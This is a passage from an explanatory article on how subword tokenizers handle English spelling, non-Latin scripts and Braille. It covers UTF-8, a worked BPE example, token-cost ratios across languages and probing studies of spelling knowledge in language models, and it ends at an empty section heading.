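# Subword tokenization and the limits of language models on spelling, non-Latin scripts and Braille

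## How text and Braille are turned into tokens

Subword tokenization turns written text into the numbers a language model works on. A program called the tokenizer cuts the text into chunks (whole words, pieces of words, sometimes single bytes) and replaces each chunk with its number in a fixed list of tokens. When someone types "strawberry", the model receives a few numbers instead of the ten letters. Any ability it has to work with the spelling must come from training.

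That makes the tokenizer an obvious possible cause when a model miscounts letters, garbles a cipher or fails at Braille. But tokenizers do two different things to text. Merging joins the letters of common words into single tokens, which hides the letters. Fragmentation splits one character into several tokens when its script was rare in the text used to build the tokenizer. This keeps the characters apart but makes the text long and unfamiliar. English prose undergoes mostly merging and Braille characters mostly fragmentation, so a finding about one may not apply to the other.

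### Characters, code points and bytes

Computers store text as numbers before any language model comes into it. Unicode, the international standard for characters, gives each character a number, its code point. The convention is to write code points as U+ and some hexadecimal digits: U+0041 is A, and U+65E5 is the Japanese character 日. (What a reader takes for one character can be two code points. An é may have its own, or it may be an e followed by a combining accent.)

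Files and networks carry bytes, and a byte has only 256 possible values, so code points need an encoding. The usual one is UTF-8, which uses one to four bytes per character, depending on the size of its code point (Yergeau, 2003, *UTF-8, a transformation format of ISO 10646*).

| Code points | Bytes | Bit pattern | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| U+0000 to U+007F | 1 | 0xxxxxxx | A = 41 |
| U+0080 to U+07FF | 2 | 110xxxxx 10xxxxxx | Greek Α = CE 91 |
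| U+0800 to U+FFFF | 3 | 1110xxxx 10xxxxxx 10xxxxxx | 日 = E6 97 A5 |
| U+10000 to U+10FFFF | 4 | 11110xxx 10xxxxxx 10xxxxxx 10xxxxxx | 𣎴 = F0 A3 8E B4 |

To encode a character, a program writes its code point in binary and puts the digits in the places marked x. The code point of 日, 65E5, is 0110010111100101 in binary. These sixteen digits fill the sixteen free places in the three-byte pattern from left to right, giving 11100110 10010111 10100101, or E6 97 A5 in hexadecimal. The opening bits of the first byte give the length of the sequence, and every later byte begins with 10, so a program that starts reading in the middle of a text can always find where the next character starts.

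The number of bytes per character varies by script. Unaccented English letters, digits and common punctuation belong to ASCII, the old American character set, and take one byte each. Greek, Cyrillic, Hebrew and Arabic letters take two. Hindi, Thai, Chinese, Japanese and Korean characters mostly take three, and so do the Unicode characters for Braille.

### Building a vocabulary by hand

Most tokenizers today get their list of tokens from byte-pair encoding (BPE), which began in 1994 as a way of compressing files. Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015), in *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units*, adapted it to split words into smaller units. Translation systems of the time used fixed lists of 30,000 to 50,000 words and could not produce a word that was missing from the list. This was a problem for languages like German, which form new compounds freely. Of 100 rare words examined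 in the paper's German data, 56 were compounds and 21 were names. A competent translator can handle most such words by translating their parts.

Their procedure starts with a vocabulary of single characters. It counts every pair of neighbouring symbols within each word of the training text, joins the most frequent pair wherever it occurs, and adds the result to the vocabulary as a new symbol. It repeats these steps for a chosen number of joins, which is the only setting. The size of the final vocabulary is the number of initial characters plus the number of joins.

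The sample code in the paper comes with a miniature corpus: "low" five times, "lower" twice, "newest" six times and "widest" three times. Each word ends in a marker, written here as a raised dot. At the outset "e s" occurs nine times, six in "newest" and three in "widest". So do "s t" and "t ·", and the code settles ties by taking the pair it met first. The first eight joins go like this:

| Step | Join | Count | "newest" afterwards | "lower" afterwards |
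|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | e + s | 9 | n e w es t · | l o w e r · |
| 2 | es + t | 9 | n e w est · | l o w e r · |
| 3 | est + · | 9 | n e w est· | l o w e r · |
| 4 | l + o | 7 | n e w est· | lo w e r · |
| 5 | lo + w | 7 | n e w est· | low e r · |
| 6 | n + e | 6 | ne w est· | low e r · |
| 7 | ne + w | 6 | new est· | low e r · |
| 8 | new + est· | 6 | newest· | low e r · |

The corpus has ten different letters, which with the end marker makes eleven starting symbols. After eight joins the vocabulary therefore has nineteen entries.

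To split a word that was not in the corpus, the tokenizer starts from the word's characters and applies the same joins in the same order. For example, with "lowest", steps 1 to 3 assemble the ending and steps 4 and 5 assemble "low", which gives two tokens, low + est·. A grammarian would split the word in the same place, although the procedure uses only pair counts and no rules of grammar.

The words "west" and "stew" have the same four letters but are split differently. "West" becomes two tokens, w + est·. None of the eight joins applies to "stew", so it stays in five pieces: s, t, e, w and the end marker. "Newest" is a single token. Whether a letter gets its own token depends on the letters around it and on how often that combination appeared in the tokenizer's training text.

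Real vocabularies are built the same way from far more text, and the results can look haphazard. In examples from *Let's Build the GPT Tokenizer* (2025), a written guide to the tokenizers of OpenAI's GPT models, the number 127 is one token, while 677 and 804 are each split into two.

Pickled ML's *Finding Optimal Tokenizers* (2026) describes BPE as still the dominant method. The post treats the choice of vocabulary as a compression problem, in which a vocabulary of a given size should encode the training text in as few tokens as possible. Existing methods often came within 1 per cent of the optimum, so there is little left to gain by that measure. Spelling is not part of the objective, so a vocabulary can score well even if its tokens hide every letter of every common word.

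### Why any string can be encoded

The toy vocabulary can't represent "kite" because no word in the corpus contained a k. Sennrich and colleagues acknowledged in a footnote that characters absent from the training text stay unknown. Systems of that kind typically replaced any such character with one all-purpose "unknown" token, so the character was lost.

A starting vocabulary that included every Unicode character would let a tokenizer encode any Unicode text, but it would be very large. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019), the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-2, put it at more than 130,000 entries before any were joined into longer tokens, when BPE vocabularies usually held 32,000 to 64,000 in total. GPT-2 started instead from the 256 possible bytes and ended with a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Its tokenizer can still encode any Unicode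 text, because every Unicode string can be written as UTF-8 bytes and every byte has a token.

Byte-level BPE starts by merging bytes instead of characters. If a script is common in the training text, the two or three bytes of each character soon merge into one token, and characters then merge into syllables and words. The byte pairs of a rare script are never frequent enough to be merged, so a three-byte character can become three tokens.

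Radford and colleagues found that the procedure wasted vocabulary entries on variants such as "dog.", "dog!" and "dog?", so they prevented joins between different categories of character, such as letters and punctuation. They made an exception for spaces, which is why so many tokens in GPT-style vocabularies begin with a space.

Byte fallback is another way to handle characters missing from the vocabulary. The tokenizer learns its joins over characters, as in the worked example, but also keeps 256 byte tokens and uses them to encode any missing character as its UTF-8 bytes. In practice, this differs little from byte-level BPE, which may have joined two of a rare character's three bytes into one token, whereas fallback always produces three separate tokens. (Byte-level models don't join bytes at all.) Both byte fallback and byte-level BPE preserve the text exactly. Whether the model can use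 the text sensibly depends on what it learned in training about those byte tokens in that order.

### What the model receives

The tokenizer outputs a list of whole numbers. In the GPT-5 tokenizer, as Pickled ML reports, " the" (with its leading space) is 290 and " token" is 6602, so the text " the token" becomes [290, 6602]. In the older vocabulary that *Let's Build the GPT Tokenizer* walks through, " the" is 262. The numbers are labels, and their size carries no information about the word. Numbering the toy vocabulary in the order its entries arose turns "lowest" into [16, 14] and "newest" into [19]. The ending "est" is token 14 in "lowest" but part of token 19 in "newest", so the numbers don't show that the two words end alike.

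The model first looks up each token's label in a table, because the labels themselves are of little use in calculation. The table has one row per token, and each row is a vector, a list of numbers that represents the token in all later computation. The rows start as random values, and training adjusts them along with the rest of the model to improve its prediction of the next token.

*Tokenizers*, a chapter of an online course, describes a model that works on single characters and has a tiny table, with 96 numbers for each of 62 symbols, or 5,952 in total. The table in the smallest GPT-2 has 768 numbers for each of 50,257 tokens, or about 38.6 million. A language model also writes in tokens, because its output is a probability for every token on the same list. To spell a word letter by letter, it has to replace the one token it would normally use with a sequence of others.

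A token's vector can carry information about spelling only if training put it there, because the tokenizer supplies none. When "newest" and "new" are both single tokens, their vectors start out as unrelated as those of any other two tokens in the vocabulary.

### The Braille cell

Braille is a writing system read by touch. Louis Braille, a blind Frenchman, published the first version in 1829. Its unit is the cell, a block of six positions in two columns of three. Each position either has a raised dot or is empty, which allows 64 patterns, including the blank cell. Readers number the dots downwards, 1 to 3 on the left and 4 to 6 on the right. Some computer Braille adds dots 7 and 8 in a fourth row.

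The alphabet has a system to it, which the standard rulebook, *The Rules of Unified English Braille* (2024), by the International Council on English Braille, lays out in lines. The letters a to j use only the upper four dots. Adding dot 3 to each of them gives k to t in order:

| | a | b | c | d | e | f | g | h | i | j |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dots | 1 | 12 | 14 | 145 | 15 | 124 | 1245 | 125 | 24 | 245 |
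| With dot 3 added | k | l | m | n | o | p | q | r | s | t |

So k is dots 1 and 3, and t is dots 2, 3, 4 and 5. Adding dots 3 and 6 to the cells for a to e gives u, v, x, y and z. The exception is w, which is j with dot 6 added.

Braille has only 64 patterns, too few for capitals and digits to have their own cells, so it uses signs that change the meaning of what follows. In Unified English Braille (UEB), the code of most English-speaking countries, a cell with only dot 6 makes the next letter a capital. Two of these cells in a row capitalise the whole word. The number sign, dots 3456, turns the letters a to j into the digits 1 to 9 and 0. Britain's Royal National Institute of Blind People (RNIB) gives the year 2026 as an example in *eight essential braille facts*. It is written with five cells: number sign, b, j, b, f.

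All of this is Grade 1, or uncontracted, Braille, which spells words letter by letter. Even here, as *Learning to Read Braille* (2026) points out, printed characters and cells do not correspond one to one. A capital letter takes two cells, and the cell for f means 6 after a number sign.

Most books use Grade 2, or contracted, Braille. UEB has 180 contractions, according to the linguist Englebretson's encyclopedia article *Braille* (2026). Some use cells that don't stand for any English letter, such as ⠮ for "the" and ⠬ for "ing". Others reuse letters, so a c by itself means "can" and an x by itself means "it". Contractions shorten a document by about 25 per cent, according to RNIB's *What is braille?*, but the reader has to work out from context what a cell means. The cell ⠦ can be a question mark, an opening quotation mark or the word "his". The letters a and l standing by themselves mean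 "also", so a transcriber who means "al" has to put a warning sign in front.

Contractions also hide letters, much as BPE tokens do. Englebretson gives the example of "need", which contracted Braille writes as n, e and the sign for "ed", so the double e is split between two units. "Redraw" becomes r, ed, r, a, w, which splits the prefix "re". A committee chose the Braille contractions, while BPE builds its tokens from frequency counts, but both shorten common text and make its spelling harder to recover.

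None of this automatically applies to other languages. More than 130 languages have Braille codes, and those that use the Latin alphabet mostly share the letters a to z, but much of the rest differs. The cell ⠓ is h in English, the syllable "ri" in Japanese and an eighth-note G in music notation. German Braille typically leaves out the capital sign at the start of a sentence. The cell ⠭, which stands for "it" in contracted English, has five other possible readings in contracted German.

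### Three ways to type a cell

Dots on paper have to become characters before a text model can take them in, and there are three common ways of doing that.

Unicode has a block of 256 characters, U+2800 to U+28FF, one for every pattern of an eight-dot cell. The word "cat" is ⠉⠁⠞ (U+2809, U+2801, U+281E). Unicode's chart *Braille Patterns* (2025) names these characters by their dots, not by letters, which makes sense because the reading of a cell varies so much. The c in "cat", for example, is named "BRAILLE PATTERN DOTS-14". Each character takes three UTF-8 bytes, whose bits record which dots are raised.

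Braille ASCII is an older notation that is still a common file format for embossers and Braille displays. It assigns one keyboard character to each six-dot cell, as listed in the University of Edinburgh's *Braille ASCII values*. Letters stand for themselves, so "cat" is written cat. The other cells use the remaining characters. For example, the comma stands for the capital sign, # for the number sign, ! for "the", and the digit 4 for a full stop. The table prints letters as capitals, but case doesn't change the cell, and samples often use lower case.

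The last option is to write out the dot numbers, with a separator between cells. "Cat" without its capital is then 14 1 2345.

| Text | Unicode Braille | Braille ASCII | Dot numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat | ⠉⠁⠞ | cat | 14 1 2345 |
| Cat | ⠠⠉⠁⠞ | ,cat | 6 14 1 2345 |
| 16 | ⠼⠁⠋ | #af | 3456 1 124 |
| the (Grade 2) | ⠮ | ! | 2346 |
| she (Grade 2) | ⠩⠑ | %e | 146 15 |

A person with a conversion chart can move between the three columns, but a tokenizer receives them as entirely different strings. *BrailleBench* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests on digital Braille text, gives the opening of a school arithmetic problem in Grade 1 Braille ASCII as ",janet's ducks lay #af eggs per day4". Someone who knows no Braille can read most of that, and the tokenizer can reuse its tokens for "ducks" and "eggs". In Grade 2, the next sentence begins ",%e eats ?ree", where familiar characters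 have different meanings: the percent sign is "sh" and the question mark is "th". Zhang and colleagues also warn that one keyboard character per cell does not mean one token per cell. The number of tokens depends on how the model's tokenizer splits the symbols, and the contracted Grade 2 version can produce more tokens even though it has fewer cells.

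## What can be derived from the tokenizer alone

A tokenizer is a fixed procedure, so anyone can work out what it does to a string without running a model. With the byte-based tokenizers of most current models, joining the tokens' strings reproduces the original text exactly, so the letters of "strawberry" can be recovered from its token numbers. A programmer could write a spelling table for GPT-2 with 50,257 lines, one per token, and a short program could use it to count the r's in any word correctly. Tokenization therefore doesn't make spelling impossible, so if it causes models' spelling errors, it must do so by making the table hard to learn or use.

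This only holds if the tokenizer has a token for every byte. T5, an older Google model, has no byte tokens. In *Building the First ML Model for Grade 2 Braille*, the developer prasanthmj gave T5's tokenizer a string of five Braille cells and got back five copies of the "unknown" token. Any two Braille words of the same length therefore become identical input, and training cannot teach T5 to tell them apart.

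*Efficiency Measured in English* (2026) points out that counting unknown tokens, engineers' usual check for this sort of problem, is useless for tokenizers with byte fallback because they never produce unknown tokens. On Odia, a language of eastern India, the tokenizer of the small open model TinyLlama had an unknown-token rate of 0.0 per cent, yet 93.6 per cent of its tokens carried no lexical content.

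### Similarity disappears

Token numbers are only labels, so two words that share most of their letters have nothing visibly in common once tokenized. A model that reads letters needs to recognise 26 of them, and a rule such as "drop the last letter" applies to every word. A model that reads merged tokens has to learn the spelling of each token as a separate fact, and nothing in the input shows that a rule learned on one token applies to another.

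### Merging and fragmentation in one measure

Well below one token per character means merging, and more than one means fragmentation. In an example from the University of New Mexico's series on language model literacy, GPT-4's tokenizer turns "I would like to buy a train ticket to Tokyo, please." into 13 tokens, one for each word and punctuation mark, or about a quarter of a token per character. A model asked for the third letter of "ticket" therefore receives the word as a single number.

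Ol Chiki, the script of the Indian language Santali, and Tifinagh, which some Berber languages use, are at the other extreme. *Universal Byte-Level Encoding* (2026) reports that byte-level BPE produced exactly three tokens per character for short words in both scripts, even with a vocabulary of 64,000 tokens built from 101 languages. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) compared four tokenizers on 169 scripts and found that the token rates fell into two groups, one for scripts with learned subwords and the other for those left as raw bytes.

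Some words undergo both effects at once. *UTF-8 Plumbing* (Firestone, Ugare and colleagues, 2025) shows how GPT-4's tokenizer splits the opening of the *Rigveda*, अग्निमीळे, which has nine code points and 27 bytes, into 12 tokens. One token contains a complete vowel-suppressing sign plus the first two bytes of the following letter, whose last byte is a separate token. Fragmentation reliably keeps characters in separate tokens only when the tokenizer has learned no joins for the script. When it has learned some, token boundaries can fall almost anywhere. The tokenizer of the Chinese model Qwen3 avoids this problem with Serbian Cyrillic, splitting "Град градила" into five tokens, all made of whole characters.

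### Braille byte by byte

The code point of a Braille cell follows from its dots. Unicode assigns dots 1 to 6 the values 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, and the values of the raised dots add up to the cell's offset from U+2800. The letter c has dots 1 and 4, so its offset is 1 + 8 = 9 and its code point is U+2809. Three-byte UTF-8 splits the code point's sixteen bits into 0010, 100000 and 001001, which gives the bytes 11100010 10100000 10001001, or E2 A0 89.

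Every six-dot cell begins with E2 A0. The last six bits of the third byte are the six dots themselves, read from dot 6 on the left to dot 1 on the right. (Dots 7 and 8 affect the second byte, which becomes A1, A2 or A3.)

| Letter | Dots | Sum | Bytes | Letter with dot 3 added | Sum | Bytes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 1 | E2 A0 81 | k | 5 | E2 A0 85 |
| c | 14 | 9 | E2 A0 89 | m | 13 | E2 A0 8D |
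| j | 245 | 26 | E2 A0 9A | t | 30 | E2 A0 9E |

The bytes preserve the regularity of the Braille alphabet. Adding dot 3 always adds 4 to the last byte, so a program could turn any letter from a to j into its partner from k to t with a single addition. Tokenization hides this relation because the vectors for 89 and 8D, the last bytes of c and m, start out unrelated. The model would have to learn from examples that the two cells differ by one dot.

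If the tokenizer splits Braille into single bytes, "cat" becomes nine tokens: E2, A0, 89, E2, A0, 81, E2, A0, 9E. E2 and A0 repeat for every letter, so only every third token distinguishes one letter from another.

A tokenizer that can encode any byte needs at most three tokens per cell. If Braille were common enough in the training text, BPE would first join E2 and A0, which occur together in every cell, reducing the count to two. Another 64 joins would give each cell its own token. Cook (2025), in *chatgpt tokens and unicode*, found that most characters up to U+FFFF, a range that includes Braille, take two or three tokens in GPT-3.5's tokenizer. The snowman ☃, which like Braille has three bytes starting with E2, takes two. *Vision-Braille* (2024), a project on translating Chinese Braille, added 63 cells to Qwen3-8B's vocabulary, which suggests that the model had no single tokens for them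 before.

The same cells are tokenized differently in the other two notations. In Braille ASCII, "cat" is written as cat, which an English-heavy vocabulary is likely to hold as one token, so the separate letters are not visible in the token sequence. In dot numbers, "cat" is 14 1 2345. The Qwen tokenizer examined in *How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen?* (2026) splits every number into single digits, so this becomes seven digit tokens plus the separators, about as many as in the fully split Unicode version.

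### What fragmentation costs

If English takes a quarter of a token per character and a fully fragmented script takes three, a text of equal length needs about twelve times as many tokens in that script. Measured ratios are close to this. *The Indic Token Tax in 2026* (Arimbur, Ghosh and Sam, 2026) counts tokens for 2,009 sentences in 25 combinations of language and script from India and divides by the count for the same sentences in English. The ratio for Santali in Ol Chiki was 12.76 with GPT-4's tokenizer and 13.72 with the newer one that OpenAI introduced with GPT-4o and also uses for GPT-5.

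By the same arithmetic, English in fully fragmented Grade 1 Unicode Braille would need roughly twelve times as many tokens as in print. Grade 2 would need about nine times as many, because contractions save around a quarter of the cells.

The table gives some of the ratios that Arimbur and colleagues measured. Sarvam-30B is an Indian model with a vocabulary built for Indian languages.

| Language (script) | GPT-4 | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3 | Sarvam-30B |
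|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi (Devanagari) | 4.78 | 1.57 | 2.81 | 1.31 |
| Tamil (Tamil) | 7.63 | 1.98 | 3.07 | 1.47 |
| Mizo (Latin) | 1.96 | 1.81 | 1.95 | 1.78 |
| Odia (Odia) | 12.48 | 5.01 | 5.58 | 1.43 |
| Santali (Ol Chiki) | 12.76 | 13.72 | 6.44 | 1.81 |

GPT-4o's vocabulary is twice the size of GPT-4's, and the change helped Hindi and Tamil a great deal but did not help Santali. *Inherited Weights* (Câmara, 2026) found similar unevenness across 31 languages, using articles of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Amharic needed 10.0 times as many tokens as English with an older tokenizer and 6.8 times as many with GPT-4o's. Yorùbá still needed 3.1 times as many, although it uses Latin letters, many of them with accents or dots below. Mizo also uses the Latin alphabet, yet it needs about 1.8 to 2 times as many tokens as English with every tokenizer in the table.

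The high ratios depend on what a vocabulary covers and are not fixed for a language. Arimbur and colleagues also compared texts in South Asian languages with the same texts typed in Latin letters. With GPT-4's tokenizer, the Latin version needed 25 to 53 per cent as many tokens. With Sarvam-1, an earlier Indian model, the Latin version needed 55 to 86 per cent more tokens for nine of the languages. Two tokenizers give the same figures for a script that neither vocabulary covers, because both split every character into bytes. *How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen?* found this for Lao and Burmese.

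(Counts per character need more care than counts for translated sentences. *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, puts Chinese, Japanese and Korean at 2.5 to 4.7 times the English cost per character, but notes that a Chinese character conveys more than a Latin letter, so the cost of the same content is much lower.)

Companies that sell access to models generally charge by the token, so the price rises in proportion to the ratio. Arimbur and colleagues estimate the cost of a hypothetical customer service bot that handles 100,000 chats a month on GPT-4o, each with 800 tokens of input and 400 of output in English. At November 2026 prices and exchange rates, the bot would cost 56,640 rupees (about $600) a month in English, 89,145 in Hindi and 283,601 in Odia. The estimate assumes that the users and the bot both write in the language concerned. If the bot's fixed instructions were in English,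 the gap would be smaller.

A model's context window, the maximum number of tokens it can handle at once, holds less text by the same ratio. *Measuring the Tokenization Premium* (2026) defines an "effective" window as the nominal size divided by the ratio. For example, a window of 128,000 tokens would hold only as much Odia text as fits in about 25,500 tokens of English, and only as much Santali as fits in about 9,300.

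Token counts for the same text can differ even between models from the same company. The programmer Simon Willison ran one text through the token counters of two successive Claude models and got 5,039 tokens for Opus 4.6 and 7,335 for Opus 4.7. Both models had the same price per token.

### Output that isn't text

Fragmentation also allows a new kind of error, in which a model outputs an invalid byte sequence rather than a wrong character. To write a Braille c one byte at a time, the model has to produce E2, A0 and 89 in that order. If it produces E2, A0 and then another E2, no program can decode the sequence.

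Firestone and colleagues proved that a vocabulary containing tokens that are not valid UTF-8 can always produce invalid text. A model can output any sequence of tokens from its vocabulary, including a single token, so if one token is invalid by itself, at least one possible output is invalid. Byte-level BPE and byte fallback both have such tokens, because they include lone bytes such as 0x89. A vocabulary of only whole characters would avoid the problem, but it would have to be enormous to cover all of Unicode.

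They also proved that decoding tokens one at a time can give a different result from decoding them together. A chat program that displays each token as it arrives may receive E2 A0 before 89 and print a replacement symbol (�) where the c should be. Several widely used programs for running models had this bug. The usual fix is to hold bytes back until they form a complete character. SynCode, a tool that forces a model's output to follow a grammar, checked whole characters and crashed on all 100 emoji test tasks. After Firestone and colleagues changed it to check bytes, it never crashed and got 62 per cent of the tasks right.

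The proof shows only that invalid output is possible, and a well-trained model might hardly ever produce it. To see how models learn to avoid it, Moon, Oba and colleagues (*Beyond Perplexity*, 2026) trained a small, 355-million-parameter model on English, Japanese, Korean and Chinese. Its vocabulary had just 8,000 tokens, so it often fell back on bytes. Throughout training, they gave it the first bytes of a character and checked how it continued.

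The model's perplexity, a measure of how well it predicts text, levelled off after 2.1 billion tokens of training. Its ability to write valid UTF-8 without any surrounding text levelled off after 4.2 billion. By the end of training, a score that gives partial credit for unfinished characters was 96.2 per cent for common characters and 95.3 per cent for rare ones, so rarity mattered less than the length of the byte sequence. When the model received only the first byte of an unseen four-byte character, it scored zero, and all 43 outputs repeated the bytes of one emoji, the only four-byte character in its training text. Braille cells have three bytes, a pattern that was more common in training.

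Valid output often encoded the wrong character. Given a sentence as context, the model completed the intended character 60.3 per cent of the time. In 51 of the failures, the model gave the correct byte sequence a higher overall probability than the one it wrote, and in all 51 it had chosen the most probable second byte. A similar error in Braille might replace E2 A0 with E2 80, which begins curly quotation marks and dashes, though Moon and colleagues did not test Braille.

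They also ran the tests on ten open models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. The share of fully valid output ranged from 0.9 per cent for the smallest Gemma 3 to 89.8 per cent for the larger Qwen 3.5. These figures overstate the problem, because a character left unfinished when the test stops counts as invalid. The results for choosing the *right* character are more informative. Llama 2, an older model with a small vocabulary, scored 33.1 per cent, against 0.5 per cent for the larger Qwen 3.5. Moon and colleagues suggest that a model with a small vocabulary gets more training on bytes. If so, the large vocabularies that let models encode Hindi in fewer tokens may also give them less training on the characters still encoded as bytes.

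Software can prevent invalid UTF-8 output by blocking any token that would break the encoding's byte pattern, but this doesn't ensure that the model outputs the right character.

### Four predictions

We can't determine from the tokenizer alone whether merging causes spelling failures, because that depends on what models learn. But if merging does cause them, four predictions follow that experiments can check.

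1. Letters inside long tokens should be harder to identify and count than letters inside short ones. A fair test has to allow for word frequency, because long tokens tend to be common words, whose spelling a model has had more chances to learn.

2. Separating the letters should help. A model that miscounts the r's in "strawberry" should do better on "s t r a w b e r r y", provided that each letter gets its own token.

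3. Fragmented scripts should be easier to manipulate character by character than merged English, even if the model understands the language less well. Deleting the third character of a Santali word, for instance, should be easier than deleting the third letter of "ticket". The prediction is weaker for partly learned scripts, where one token can straddle two characters.

4. Byte-level models should do better than subword models with similar training, because they have no merged tokens. The advantage should be large for English and small or absent for a fully fragmented script such as Ol Chiki, where a subword model already receives one token per byte. If byte-level models turned out to be just as far ahead there, something other than merging would have to explain it.

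## Probes of what models store about spelling

Probes help researchers tell whether merged tokens make spelling hard for a language model to learn or only hard to use. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on the vectors inside a finished model, whose weights stay fixed. For example, researchers could label several thousand GPT-2 tokens by whether each contains an "a", train the classifier on the vectors for most of them and test it on the rest. If it does much better than guessing, the vectors contain information that correlates with whether a token contains an "a".

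A probe may predict a word's letters from information in its vector other than spelling. Kaushal and Mahowald (2022), in *What do tokens know about their characters*, point out that roughly 12 per cent of English words contain a y but 85 per cent of adverbs do, so a vector that marks a word as an adverb is good evidence that the word contains a y. Word length also helps, because long words contain more letters of every kind. Good studies therefore compare their probes with classifiers that get random vectors or only information such as word class and length.

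Finding spelling information with a probe doesn't show that the model uses it. A probe can also miss information that the model stores in a form a simple classifier can't detect.

### Spelling in the embedding table

A language model's embedding table holds one vector per token. In *Models In a Spelling Bee*, Itzhak and Levy (2021) built a probe that tries to spell a token from its vector alone. They trained it on 32,000 tokens and tested it on 1,000 others. It spelled 32.9 per cent of the test tokens correctly for a medium-sized GPT-2, 31.8 per cent for the larger RoBERTa (another English model of that period) and 40.9 per cent for AraBERT, an Arabic model. With random vectors, it spelled none correctly.

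Some of the probe's success came from seeing similar words in training, since a probe that has seen "dog" can guess "dogs". When Itzhak and Levy removed the most similar tokens and all related word forms from the training set, the scores fell to between 16.5 and 19.5 per cent. Many of the errors were close to the correct spelling, such as "Redd" for "Reed" and "breach" for "break", but the probe also produced "Mathinge" for "Memory".

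The vectors have room for much more. Itzhak and Levy also trained a new embedding table specifically to store spelling, and a probe could then spell 93.5 per cent of the tokens held out from its training. But a RoBERTa model that started from this table soon predicted text no better than one that started from random vectors. Ordinary training seems to put only part of the spelling into the table because predicting text doesn't require more. (*Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) disagrees, and reports consistent benchmark gains from adding spelling to the embeddings.)

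Kaushal and Mahowald used their probe for an easier task, predicting whether a token contains a given letter. They reported a score of 93.7 for GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters, where guessing gives about 50. This figure is too high. Sato and Sasano (2026), in *How Do Language Models Acquire Character-Level Information?*, noticed that it seems to cover only the letter z. Kaushal and Mahowald's own letter-by-letter results are consistent with this, since four of the vowels score between 83 and 86. Over the whole alphabet, and with token lengths balanced, Sato and Sasano measured 84.0 per cent for GPT-J and 75.5 per cent for GPT-2.

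These probes are also relevant to the prediction that letters are harder to identify inside long tokens. Sato and Sasano trained a small GPT-style model in which accuracy fell from 80.4 per cent for tokens of up to three letters to 62.3 per cent for tokens of seven or more. They did not separate the effect of length from that of token frequency, and the earlier studies found conflicting effects of frequency. Common tokens were easier to spell from RoBERTa's vectors, but rare ones were, if anything, slightly easier in GPT-J.

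### How spelling gets into the vectors

Kaushal and Mahowald's main explanation for how models learn spelling is that the same word appears in training split into tokens in many ways. In GPT's tokenizer, "dictionary" with a space in front is one token. Without the space it is d + ictionary, the plural after a space is diction + aries, and the misspelling "dicionary" is d + icion + ary. They estimated that a long word like this, with its variants and misspellings, has over 200 splits in one sixth of the Pile, a large collection of training text. A model could learn separately that each of these sequences means the same thing, but learning how the tokens are spelled would cover all of them, including splits that were not in its training text.

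To test the idea, they trained simple word vectors on 1.1 billion characters of text and re-split a random share of the words, so that "schematics" might become schema + tics instead of sche + mat + ics. The letter probe scored 63.2 with the normal splits and 66.0 when they re-split 5 per cent of words. At 50 per cent the score fell to 62.3, probably because each token then appeared too rarely in such a small corpus. The gain is small, and these vectors are much simpler than a modern language model.

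Sato and Sasano looked for other sources by training their small model on altered text. On ordinary English, the probe reached 66.7 per cent.

| Training text | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary English | 66.7% |
| Each subword always replaced by the same random string | 53.8% |
| Every letter replaced at random | 58.2% |

The text in the second row keeps its grammar and meaning, but spelling is no longer linked to either. Endings such as -ly and -ed no longer indicate a part of speech, and the score drops sharply. The third row is more surprising, because text made of random letters has no spelling to learn, and Sato and Sasano expected a score of 50 per cent.

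Tokenization itself gives models some information about spelling. If a word begins with abcd, BPE produces a + bcd when the join b + c ranks above c + d, and ab + cd when the ranking is reversed. Which tokens follow each other therefore depends on the letters at their edges, and a model picks up some of this pattern by learning to predict the next token. Using a purpose-built tokenizer, Sato and Sasano got 62.4 per cent accuracy on random letters. When they destroyed the pattern by randomly swapping tokens for others of the same length, accuracy dropped to 50.1 per cent.

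They also cut English into three-letter pieces without using BPE. The probe was at chance on pieces that begin a word but reached 80.3 per cent on later pieces, where the preceding letters limit what can follow. Much of what a probe detects as spelling is thus indirect evidence that a model picks up from word endings, neighbouring tokens and the way the tokenizer splits text.

### From the embedding to the written letters

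Models can spell much better than one would expect from their embedding tables. Hiraoka and Inui (2025), in *Spelling-out is not Straightforward*, tested four models of about seven billion parameters: Llama 3 8B, Gemma 7B, Qwen2.5 7B and Amber. They used single tokens that begin a word and consist of at least five lower-case letters, from 6,130 tokens for Amber to 47,833 for Gemma. They excluded words split into several tokens because a split like token + s gives away the last letter. The prompt contained a few spelled-out examples, such as "hello" followed by "h e l l o", and then the token to spell.

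Llama 3 spelled 94.4 per cent of its tokens perfectly and Amber 58.9 per cent. All four models got the first letter right more than 94 per cent of the time. Accuracy fell with each letter but was still above 70 per cent at the fifth. Among tokens of 5 to 14 letters, length made little difference to accuracy. So the penalty for long tokens, which is clear in the embeddings of Sato and Sasano's small model, hardly appears when larger models spell a word in order.

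Hiraoka and Inui then trained probes to predict the letter at each of the first five positions from the embedding alone. In the three models with large vocabularies, the probes identified the first letter more than 80 per cent of the time, but their accuracy fell at each later position. The probes for Amber, whose vocabulary has only 32,000 tokens, were far less accurate even on the first letter.

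Hiraoka and Inui next probed each of the layers through which a language model processes its vectors (Llama 3 8B has 32). This time they applied the probe to the vector from which the model was about to write the next letter. Accuracy was moderate in the early layers, usually dipped in the middle ones and then jumped. They call the layer where accuracy jumps the "breakthrough". It came a little under halfway through the network in Llama 3 and later in Gemma. In three of the four models, this layer also had the most attention to the token being spelled. Attention is the mechanism that brings in information from earlier positions in the text, so these models seem to retrieve the letters from the original token while they are spelling it.

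However, only the layer probe benefits from the letters the model has already written. After "l i b e" for the token "libert", for example, the next letter is fairly easy to guess without any stored spelling. In the last few layers, the probe is also largely reading off the answer, since the model is about to turn that vector into a letter. Any model that spells well should show high accuracy there, so the position of the jump is more informative.

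Hiraoka and Inui also switched off the 100 most influential neurons for each letter position in Llama 3. Accuracy fell modestly for the first two letters but substantially from the third onwards. This fits the probe results, in which the first letter is mostly available in the embedding while later letters depend on further processing.

### Stored letters and letters found on request

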